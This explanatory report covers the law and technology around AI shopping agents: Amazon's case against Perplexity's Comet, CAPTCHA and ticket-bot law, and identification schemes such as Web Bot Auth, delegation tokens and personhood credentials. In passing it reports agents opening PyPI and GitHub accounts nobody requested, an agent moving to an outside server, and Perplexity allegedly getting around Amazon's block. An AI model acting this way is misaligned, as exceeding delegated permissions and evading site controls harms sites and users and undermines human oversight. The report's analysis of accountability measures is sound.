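Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and has an optional Assistant that can find and buy things for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser itself requests the pages from Amazon. The court took much of this description from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity.

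Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet agent did neither and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. Amazon had first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop using shopping agents on its site, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. When a new version of Comet appeared on the site in August 2025, Amazon blocked it, and Perplexity allegedly found a way around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

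### Whose permission counts

Perplexity argued that its Assistant has whatever permissions its user has, and that only users access Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a site can revoke such a company's access even if the users have agreed to it, and the company breaks the hacking statute if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed this reasoning and found that Amazon would probably win because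 it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had agreed to. She issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued.

The order never took effect. The appeals court paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). A three-judge panel threw it out on August 4.

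To win a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel found that Amazon would probably fail on access. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". Access means entering a system. The user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

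The panel also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution, because the hacking statute carries criminal penalties, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Courts are supposed to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The panel ruled for Perplexity on the question of access, so it did not need to decide whether a user's permission is enough authorisation, and *Power Ventures* is still good law. An agent that works in a remote browser on its developer's servers, as ChatGPT's does, could therefore fare worse than Comet, because the developer's computers would be requesting the pages. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. At some point that nobody has defined, the provider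 would be doing enough to count as the one accessing the site.

The ruling protects agents most when they act on the user's own computer and in the user's own account, which is also where passive checks are weakest. But the court assumed that the user gave the instructions, and it said little about an assistant that places an order nobody asked for.

### Amazon turns to its terms

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex (2026). This argument nearly treats a site's right to exclude agents as a safety measure. It is reasonable for agents that exceed their instructions, but the dispute was about agents that shoppers had asked for help. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so it has a reason to exclude rival agents whether or not they are dangerous.

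The court turned Amazon down on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But in a footnote to the August ruling, the panel had written that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service. The panel also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

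*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, and that it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could matter a great deal, because the panel limited its decision to the facts before it. At that point, the appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order, and no court had ruled on the amended claims.

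The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. Unlike a CAPTCHA, this notice states that the owner has refused permission. The notice that restrained Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays did the same. Amazon's notice also strengthens a contract claim, since a customer who has read it can hardly argue that the rule was hidden.

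### A CAPTCHA as a lock on a copyrighted page

Site owners can also use copyright law. Section 1201 forbids supplying tools designed to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and an early case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), applied it to CAPTCHAs. RMG Technologies supplied ticket brokers with software that bought tickets automatically from Ticketmaster's website. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against RMG. She reasoned that the CAPTCHA was such a measure because Ticketmaster's web pages were copyrighted and buyers had to solve it to reach the ticket pages. Ticketmaster's hacking claim was weaker because the company had not shown the necessary $5,000 of harm.

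As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave its software to brokers, who ran it themselves with some continuing help from RMG. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers instead. Alternatively, the RMG case may be a sign that Amazon could still win on a different legal theory.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG* is one trial judge's preliminary view, and it leaves difficult points open. Section 1201 defines circumvention as avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a measure without the copyright owner's authority. An agent that solves the puzzle arguably does none of these, because it gives the answer the site requires. A federal court in New York held in 2004 that using someone else's valid password was not circumvention, although other courts have disagreed. If that view prevailed for CAPTCHAs, an agent that bypassed the puzzle would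 break the law but one that solved it would not, even though the owner wanted to exclude both.

The measure must also protect a copyrighted work, and a bare sign-up form contains little that copyright covers. The Ninth Circuit doesn't require proof that the circumvention led to copying, but the Federal Circuit has required some connection to infringement.

A CAPTCHA can still count as an access control under the statute even if nearly every agent can solve it. The test is whether a measure, in its ordinary operation, requires some information or process before it grants access. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the claim that a robots.txt file, in which a site merely asks crawlers to stay away, controls access in this sense.

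The ban on tools covers only products that are mainly designed or marketed for circumvention, or that have little other commercial use. A model trained only to solve CAPTCHAs, like the one that Wu and colleagues decided not to release, would be at much greater risk of falling under the ban than a general-purpose browser agent, which has plenty of other uses.

Reddit and Google have both brought section 1201 claims over the copying of search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in New York, alleging that they had got around Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from its search results. As evidence, Reddit described a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, whose contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. In December 2025, Google sued one of those data companies in California for allegedly evading a system that separates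 human searchers from programs.

Google's complaint fits the statute better than Reddit's, because Google built the barrier it says the defendant evaded. Reddit relies on Google's barrier around posts that Reddit's users wrote. Both suits concern bulk copying, so even a clear win for Google or Reddit might not settle whether an agent may solve a CAPTCHA to buy a single ticket.

### Ticket sales

Congress addressed ticket bots directly in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The act forbids circumventing a security measure or access control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or rules on buying order. Unlike section 1201, it doesn't require that the measure protect a copyrighted work.

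Congress aimed the BOTS Act at ticket brokers, and the Federal Trade Commission's first cases under it, in 2021, were against three New York brokers that bought tickets in bulk. But the act's ban on circumvention doesn't depend on how many tickets someone buys. It could arguably apply if an agent solves a CAPTCHA to buy a single ticket for a blind user and the seller uses that CAPTCHA to enforce a limit of four per customer. The counterargument is that solving a test isn't circumventing it. A prosecution over one ticket seems very unlikely, and a ticket seller can't sue under the act itself.

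### Rules outside the United States

British ticket law is more lenient towards a user whose agent buys one ticket for personal use, because it only bans using software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, and only when this is done for financial gain. European Union law forbids traders to resell tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get around purchase limits or other buying rules. The American act prohibits the circumvention itself as well as the resale.

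Hacking laws also differ between countries. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the visitor isn't entitled to control access and lacks the consent of someone who is. On a shop's website, that right belongs more naturally to the shop than to its customer, so Perplexity's argument from user permission looks weaker in Britain. EU countries must criminalise serious cases of intentional access without right when the intruder infringes a security measure. A CAPTCHA could therefore matter more in the EU than under the American hacking statute, which doesn't mention security measures, but only if a court accepts that a test for humans counts as a security measure.

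### When no person chose the act

All these laws are written for cases where a person decided to do something. But nobody asked Claude Mythos 5 to open accounts on its way to PyPI. ZwillGen notes that under the Ninth Circuit's reading, an agent can't intentionally access a computer. If no person intended the access either, the hacking statute probably applies to nobody. One of the judges raised this problem at the June hearing, asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The court didn't have to answer him, because Comet's users had given the instructions.

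Contract law doesn't depend on intent in the same way, and under it the user is the first candidate for liability. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A user whose agent clicks "I agree" may therefore be bound by terms she never saw. She is also the easiest person for a site to find, because the account is in her name. Yet she usually has the least control over how the agent behaves at a checkpoint.

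The more likely claim against an operator or developer is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The second argument is harder to make now that developers have published reports of agents opening accounts without permission. An operator that switched off the confirmation step OpenAI recommends for CAPTCHAs would also find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

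A site that sues over fake accounts might still recover little. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial, and fake accounts rarely cause any other kind. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. But they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a company's cost of removing fake accounts.

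## Letting agents identify themselves

A site can hold someone responsible for an agent's conduct only if it can find out who sent the agent. CAPTCHAs and passive checks don't help, because at best they show that a visitor is probably software. Several proposals since 2024 would have agents state who runs them and, in some versions, whose instructions they follow and what that person has permitted them to do.

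*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, recommends that a service check three things before any important action: who sent the agent, whether that person's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap. None of these checks requires knowing whether a human is at the keyboard.

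### How an agent signs a request

The most developed proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard. Sites have long recognised bots by the name in their requests, which any program can copy, or by their network address, which a cloud company may rent to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature, using a general method for signing web requests called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

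1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. When the agent sends a request, its software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key. It also adds the time of signing, an expiry time and the domain that holds the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature. A company such as Cloudflare can do this for the sites it serves.
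4. The site applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

Let $m$ be the signed parts of the request, including the times. The agent's software uses the private key $sk$ to compute $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$. The site then uses the public key $pk$ to compute $\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which equals 1 if the signature matches and 0 otherwise. Nobody without $sk$ can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, and any change to $m$ makes the check fail.

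A simplified request looks like this:

```
GET /concerts/42
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: operator.example
Signature-Input: covers method, host, path, Signature-Agent
                 created 12:00:00, expires 12:01:00
                 key 7f3a, tag web-bot-auth
Signature: k9Xv...Qe2
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. The remaining lines give the domain that holds the public key, the parts the signature covers, and the signature itself.

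An agent can comply with the draft while signing much less than this. If it signs only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent line, anyone who intercepts the signature can reuse it for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent signs a digest of them, a short code computed from the contents. For example, if a shop says an agent ordered eight tickets and the operator says it ordered one, a signature without the digest can't settle the dispute.

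### Status and adoption

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group that October, and the group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. It is still a draft, and the September version expires in March 2027.

Companies began using it well before then. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all sign at least some requests from their platforms. Google signs only part of the traffic from Google-Agent, which fetches pages at users' request. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to also keep checking network addresses.

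Meta's assistant Muse, which browses and shops from cloud servers, began identifying itself later. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on some of Muse's requests from around October 12. Meta had not announced the change. Segura described the number of signed requests as relatively small but gave no figures, so it is unclear how much agent traffic is signed.

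### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". It also doesn't identify the operator, so the site still has to know who is behind the domain.

Even this limited proof could have helped the Philadelphia police trace the false homicide tip. If the request had carried Anthropic's signature and the police system had checked it, the police could have contacted Anthropic the same day.

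Signing would probably have helped less with PyPI, because Anthropic believed that the test environment had no internet connection and so had little reason to set up signing there. A developer could guard against this kind of mistake by signing all traffic where it leaves the company's network, so that the agent can't skip the signature or get the key. But that wouldn't cover an agent that had moved to an outside server.

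An agent that identifies itself may still ignore a site's requests. According to Search Engine Journal, Google-Agent ignores requests in robots.txt to stay away, whereas the equivalent tools from OpenAI and Anthropic respect them. A site that wants to keep Google-Agent out has to block it. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* warns that attackers can hijack trusted agents, in which case the signature remains valid while the agent works for the attacker.

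### Adding the user's permission

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose handling it by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind "log in with" buttons. Their design uses three digital credentials, called tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

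For example, a delegation token might let an agent buy one concert ticket for up to $80 before Friday. Let $U$ be the set of actions the user herself may take on the site, $D$ the actions she has delegated, and $P$ the actions the site permits agents to take. The agent may take action $a$ only if

$$a \in U \cap D \cap P.$$

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is mostly about $P$. An agent that exceeds its instructions has gone outside $D$, which a CAPTCHA doesn't test. A delegation token lets the site check $D$ without guessing the agent's purpose. Claude Mythos 5, for example, would have had no token for opening a PyPI account.

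$D$ is difficult to write because people give instructions such as "sort out my trip to Lisbon", and somebody has to turn them into exact permissions. South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into explicit rules that people can inspect. If the rules are too broad, the agent can do damage with a valid token. If they are too narrow, the user gets constant requests for approval and may stop reading them.

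A delegation token is also imperfect evidence of consent. An agent working in its user's logged-in browser might be able to approve its own token, which would prove only that something with access to the user's account had clicked "yes". Approval on a separate device that the agent can't operate would be better evidence. Even so, the token limits the loss to $80 if someone hijacks the agent.

Sites also want to act against individual abusive users of a shared agent. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users on a site and 50 of them abuse the site. If all the assistant's requests carry the same signature, the site must either tolerate the 50 or block the other 99,950 as well. Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site block one account behind an agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. But a blocked user could open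 another account with the assistant's operator, so the operator would need good sign-up checks.

### Identifiers for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information, including whether the system has a safety certification or whom to contact to shut it down. Under Web Bot Auth, by contrast, many sessions of the same assistant can share one identity.

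Instance identifiers would have been useful in the GitHub incident, where agents in later runs took over accounts that an earlier agent had opened. If GitHub had required an identifier at each login, it could have seen that different agents were now using the accounts. The drawback is that if a user's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, sites can combine their records of what she does. Using a different identifier for each site would reduce this privacy risk but make it harder to connect incidents across sites.

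The IETF is already discussing a simpler version. Its *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A site could then notice when an agent described as a news reader starts opening accounts. Because the operator writes the file, a site should check its claims against the agent's behaviour.

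### Visa's scheme for shopping agents

Payment networks have a reason to combine these pieces, because somebody has to bear the loss when a cardholder disputes an agent's purchase. In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a shop. The signature is valid for a short time and only for a particular shop and page, and a label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send payment information and details that help the shop recognise an existing customer.

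The shop therefore gets evidence about the agent, the customer and the payment together, and Visa can withdraw its approval of an agent that misbehaves. Mastercard built Agent Pay on the same foundation, and Agent Pay later handled the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands, according to Rijo.

These schemes apply only to payments made through a card network. They don't cover free email accounts, code submissions or police tip forms, and the agents in the 2026 incidents did most of their damage without buying anything.

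### If dishonest agents don't sign

A spammer has no reason to sign requests with a key that leads back to him. Meunier and Major accept this and write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised". The usual reply is that once honest agents sign, sites can treat unsigned automation more strictly.

That reply assumes that a site can tell which unsigned visitors are automated. People don't sign their requests either, so the site still needs an error-prone passive check. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or evading anything.

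The earlier example of a site with 1,000,000 daily visits shows how much signing would help. Agents make 1,000 of the visits, and the check flags 98.8 percent of agents and 0.2 percent of people. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents are dishonest.

| | Nobody signs | The 900 honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents flagged | 889 | 0 |
| Dishonest agents flagged | 99 | 99 |
| People flagged | 1,998 | 1,998 |
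| Dishonest agents as a share of all flagged visits | 3.3% | 4.7% |

Signing spares honest agents the check, which benefits their users. But the site catches no more dishonest agents than before, and it still turns away about 20 people for each agent it catches. If it makes the check stricter, it will turn away more people.

The reply works much better where there are no human visitors. A site can set up a separate entrance for software and refuse every unsigned request there, without having to detect agents. For the ordinary entrance, Loosemore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, or a way to undo the transaction. These apply equally to people, signed agents and agents posing as people.

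Dishonest agents can also sign their requests. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key, and an operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new domain. A signature from an unfamiliar domain therefore deserves little trust, and the system protects a site mainly by letting it recognise operators that have behaved well for some time.

### Reasons to stay silent

An honest operator may also prefer not to sign if sites use the signature to shut its agents out. Suppose a site admits signed agents with probability $g$, detects unsigned ones with probability $d$, and blocks every agent it detects. Let $V$ be what access is worth to the operator and $L$ what it loses if a site catches its agent in disguise, through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Signing is worth $gV$ on average and staying silent is worth $(1-d)V - dL$, so the operator does better by signing when

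$$g > 1-d\left(1+\frac{L}{V}\right).$$

If the check detects 20 percent of unsigned agents and there is no penalty for getting caught, an operator gains by signing only if sites admit more than 80 percent of signed agents. If the penalty is twice the value of access, the threshold drops to 40 percent. A large company with a reputation to lose is therefore more likely to sign than a small one that can disappear. If the check detects nothing, an operator never gains by signing in this model, even if sites admit every signed agent. Signing also helps sites tell an operator's real agents from impostors, a benefit the model leaves out.

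In autumn 2026, many sites gave agents little reason to sign their requests. Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge, 2026) summarises a report that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab had blocked agents from customer accounts for security reasons, and that Yelp would admit only agents that paid for its data. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's.

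Meta's Muse gave no name that Amazon could list in its robots.txt file, but Amazon still blocked it, relying on its conditions of use instead (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). About three weeks after the block started, Muse began signing some requests. Meta may have hoped that identification would restore some access, or it may have planned the change long before.

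An agent in its user's own browser has the strongest incentive not to identify itself. It looks much like the customer, so $d$ is low, and the ruling on Perplexity's Comet reduced the legal risk in $L$, at least under American hacking law. Sites could counter this incentive by offering signed agents benefits that disguised ones can't get, such as higher limits or fewer interruptions. Refusing every agent that identifies itself would be bad for oversight, because it rewards the operators that are hardest to trace.

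### Who keeps the list of trusted agents

A site that receives an unfamiliar signature needs to judge the operator behind it, and most sites will probably leave this to a supplier. Cloudflare is already in a powerful position. It proposed Web Bot Auth, one of its employees co-wrote the draft with a Google employee, and it checks signatures for the sites it serves. It also keeps lists of approved bots, including a category for agents that act for individual users, which Lee describes in *The age of agents*.

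Agent Community calls Cloudflare's approval programme both quality control and gatekeeping. Operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and they drop off the list if their traffic stops. Unlike large AI companies, new developers could get stuck, because their agents may need approval before they can generate enough traffic to qualify for it.

According to Cloudflare, a system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Signed agents give up anonymity for accountability. Using a single approval list also gives up some decentralisation, although the protocol doesn't require one. In November 2026, Cloudflare announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act on someone's behalf. Rijo reports that Cloudflare hadn't named the members, so it is hard to tell whether smaller developers and site owners will have a say.

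A central list does help with oversight. If an operator's agents start breaking into systems, the list's maintainer can cut them off from a large part of the web within minutes, whereas separate sites might take weeks to notice. But the maintainer could also use that power to exclude a competitor. Published criteria, a right of appeal and several competing lists would reduce that danger. A site can also check signatures itself and keep its own list, but it would have to judge every new operator, and few small sites have the time.

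## Proving a person or a device without a puzzle

A site that checks agent signatures still has to guess whether an unsigned visitor is a person, though most are. It would have to guess less if people could also prove something about themselves, but few want to identify themselves on every page they open. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on credentials that prove one fact about their holder and reveal nothing else. Newer systems use these credentials to verify a visitor's device or to verify that the visitor is a real person.

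### How Privacy Pass works

A site that has checked a visitor once can save a cookie in the browser and skip the check next time, but the cookie also lets the site track that visitor between sessions. Privacy Pass replaces the cookie with tokens that don't reveal who is spending them. The IETF published it in June 2024 as three documents, RFC 9576 to 9578. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe four parties: the visitor's browser, the site, an attester that checks the visitor, and an issuer that signs tokens. One company can fill several of these roles. A visit works like this:

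1. The site asks the browser for a token and names an issuer it trusts.
2. If the browser has saved a suitable token from an earlier check, it sends that one.
3. Otherwise, the attester checks the visitor, for example with a CAPTCHA, a test of the device, or proof of a valid account.
4. If the visitor passes, the browser creates a random message, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the original.
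5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original message. The message and signature together are the token.
6. The browser sends the token to the site, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already spent the token.

A method called a blind signature makes the disguise possible. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* offers two ways of signing, one of which uses blind signatures based on RSA, a common form of encryption. In a toy version with small numbers, the issuer publishes $n=33$ and $e=3$ and keeps $d=7$ secret. All results are remainders after division by 33.

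Suppose the browser's message is 5. It picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and multiplies the message by the factor's cube:

$$5\cdot 2^3 = 40 \equiv 7 \pmod{33}$$

The issuer receives 7 and signs it by raising it to its secret power:

$$7^7 \equiv 28 \pmod{33}$$

The browser divides by its blinding factor and gets $28/2=14$, the signature on 5. Dividing by 2 is enough because the secret power undoes the cube, so exactly one factor of 2 remains. Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public numbers:

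$$14^3 = 2744 \equiv 5 \pmod{33}$$

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the site sees only 5 and 14. Even if the issuer later obtains the site's records, it can't connect the two pairs, because other messages could also have produced 7. For example, a browser with the message 13 and the blinding factor 4 would have sent the same number. More computing power wouldn't help, because 7 contains no information about which message the browser chose.

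Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret power, so real keys are much larger. The IETF's test examples use 2048-bit keys, which are 617 digits long. Real systems also scramble the message before signing. Without that step, a cheat could pick 14 as a signature, cube it to get 5, and present the pair as a token even though the issuer never signed it.

The cryptography protects the token, but the token is only as reliable as the attester's check. If the attester uses picture grids, an agent that can solve picture grids will get valid tokens. Saved tokens also reduce the work for both people and attackers, who solve one puzzle instead of 30 if each puzzle earns 30 tokens.

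Attackers can also pool their tokens. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many browsers collect tokens and give them to one browser to spend. The site can't easily stop this, because it can't tell whether two tokens came from the same visitor, so the attester or issuer has to limit how many tokens it hands out. IETF drafts also propose a reverse flow, in which the issuer asks for a token from the site before it supplies more. A site could then cut off a misbehaving visitor without learning who it was.

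### Vouching for the device

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with evidence from hardware. Many phones and computers contain a protected chip holding a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The attester sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it along with facts about the device's state, and the attester checks the signature. The issuer can then supply a Privacy Pass token, so the site learns only that the visitor has an acceptable device. According to sysdesign-wiki's notes on a Cloudflare post, Apple acts as the attester for iCloud Private Relay, which hides users' network addresses, and the system handles billions of tokens a day.

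Device attestation depends on a certified chip rather than a puzzle, so better models don't weaken it much. An agent on a rented server will usually fail it, and a bulk attacker has to buy devices. If a used phone costs $50 and the attester allows each phone 100 tokens a day, a million tokens a day would take 10,000 phones, or $500,000. But someone who wants ten accounts needs only one phone, which they probably already own. Like a passive check, device attestation can't tell an agent in its user's own browser from the user.

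A flaw in one kind of device can also undermine trust in tokens from other devices. Davidson and colleagues point out that a site normally can't tell which attester vouched for a token. If attackers defeat one attester, the site can't trust any tokens from an issuer that relies on it until the issuer drops the attester or the maker fixes the flaw.

### One credential per person

A shop will sell one customer ten phones, so device checks don't limit what a single person can do. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person, without showing which one. They set two requirements:

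1. **One credential per person per issuer.** The issuer checks at enrolment that the person doesn't already have one. It also takes steps against theft and transfer, such as expiry dates or regular re-checks.
2. **Unlinkable use.** Each site knows the holder by a different pseudonym. Sites and issuers can't connect the holder's activity across sites, even if they pool their records.

Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs an offline element, such as a visit in person or a passport that the holder once had to apply for. Enrolment doesn't have to involve biometrics; a government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

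In a common design, each credential contains a secret number $k$. The holder's device combines it with the name of the site $s$ to produce a pseudonym,

$$N_s = H(k,s),$$

where $H$ is a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. The same person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. On another site the pseudonym is different, and nobody without $k$ can connect the two. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a genuine credential without revealing which one.

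A site doesn't have to limit people to one account. Adler and colleagues also want several competing issuers, so the limit per person is usually higher than one. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, someone enrolled with all five can open 15 accounts. That is too many for an online vote, but the limit would still stop most of the bulk sign-ups that site owners worry about.

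### World ID

World, formerly called Worldcoin, runs the largest system of this kind. Its Orb device photographs a person's eyes and face, derives a code from the irises, and checks that nobody with a matching code has already enrolled. In March 2026, World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). Adler and colleagues cite 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. The 2026 figure is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so an ordinary site that required World ID would turn away nearly everybody.

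The company is trying to change that. In April 2026 it began open-sourcing an upgraded protocol so that any app could use it for logins (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). World now offers banks tools that combine credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's app can hold three types of proof, but that one of them, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb.

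In January 2026, Tools for Humanity, the company that led the development of World ID, told Spain's data protection authority that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. The company argued that it wasn't handling the specially protected kind of biometric data, because it didn't aim to identify anyone. In a formal warning, AEPD (2026) replied that the iris code might well qualify, because it is used to verify that a person is unique and hasn't registered before. The authority also doubted that users fully controlled the data on their own phones, since they could reach it only through the company's app. Tools for Humanity postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). The warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's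 iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) explains.

The AEPD's objection is hard to design around because it concerns the one-per-person rule itself. To enforce that rule with biometrics, an issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. The AEPD considers this kind of identification much harder to justify than local authentication, such as unlocking a phone with a face.

Errors also accumulate as the system grows. If two different people's codes match by mistake with probability $f$, and $N$ people have enrolled, the system wrongly rejects a newcomer with probability

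$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of error, a system with 18 million members would wrongly reject 1.8 percent of newcomers, and one with a billion members would wrongly reject 63 percent. A worldwide system would need a far lower error rate or a good way to appeal.

### Government identity wallets

Governments already keep lists of people, so they can avoid most of this comparison. A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores official documents and lets the holder share selected facts, such as being over 18. A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on existing documents such as passports and digital driving licences, and note that British Columbia already issues something similar.

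A wallet doesn't automatically provide unlinkable use. Estonia's national identity card, for instance, isn't designed to hide which holder is using it. If a wallet shows two sites the same signed document, the sites can compare the signatures and recognise the holder. Single-use copies prevent this, but a government that kept a record of every copy could still trace the holder with the sites' help. Adler and colleagues' definition doesn't allow such tracing, so a wallet would need zero-knowledge proofs or a similar method to meet it.

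### Lending a credential to an agent

Neither World ID nor a government wallet proves that a person is present when the credential is used. World Foundation, the organisation behind World ID, concedes this in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a letter warning American financial regulators that people can steal, transfer or share credentials. The letter distinguishes human presence (a live person is taking part right now) from human continuity (this is the same person who enrolled), and holding a credential establishes neither.

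Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes AgentKit, World's toolkit for letting verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents. In a demonstration described in Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, agents found an online shop, applied a discount and ordered from a batch of 500 "Human in the Loop" hats. Each verified person could get only one hat, no matter how many agents they ran.

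The cap on hats worked, but it would have worked just as well if an agent had ordered a hat its owner didn't want. A personhood credential limits how much an agent can do in one person's name, but it doesn't establish whether that person asked for any of it. A delegation token of the kind South and colleagues propose would address that better.

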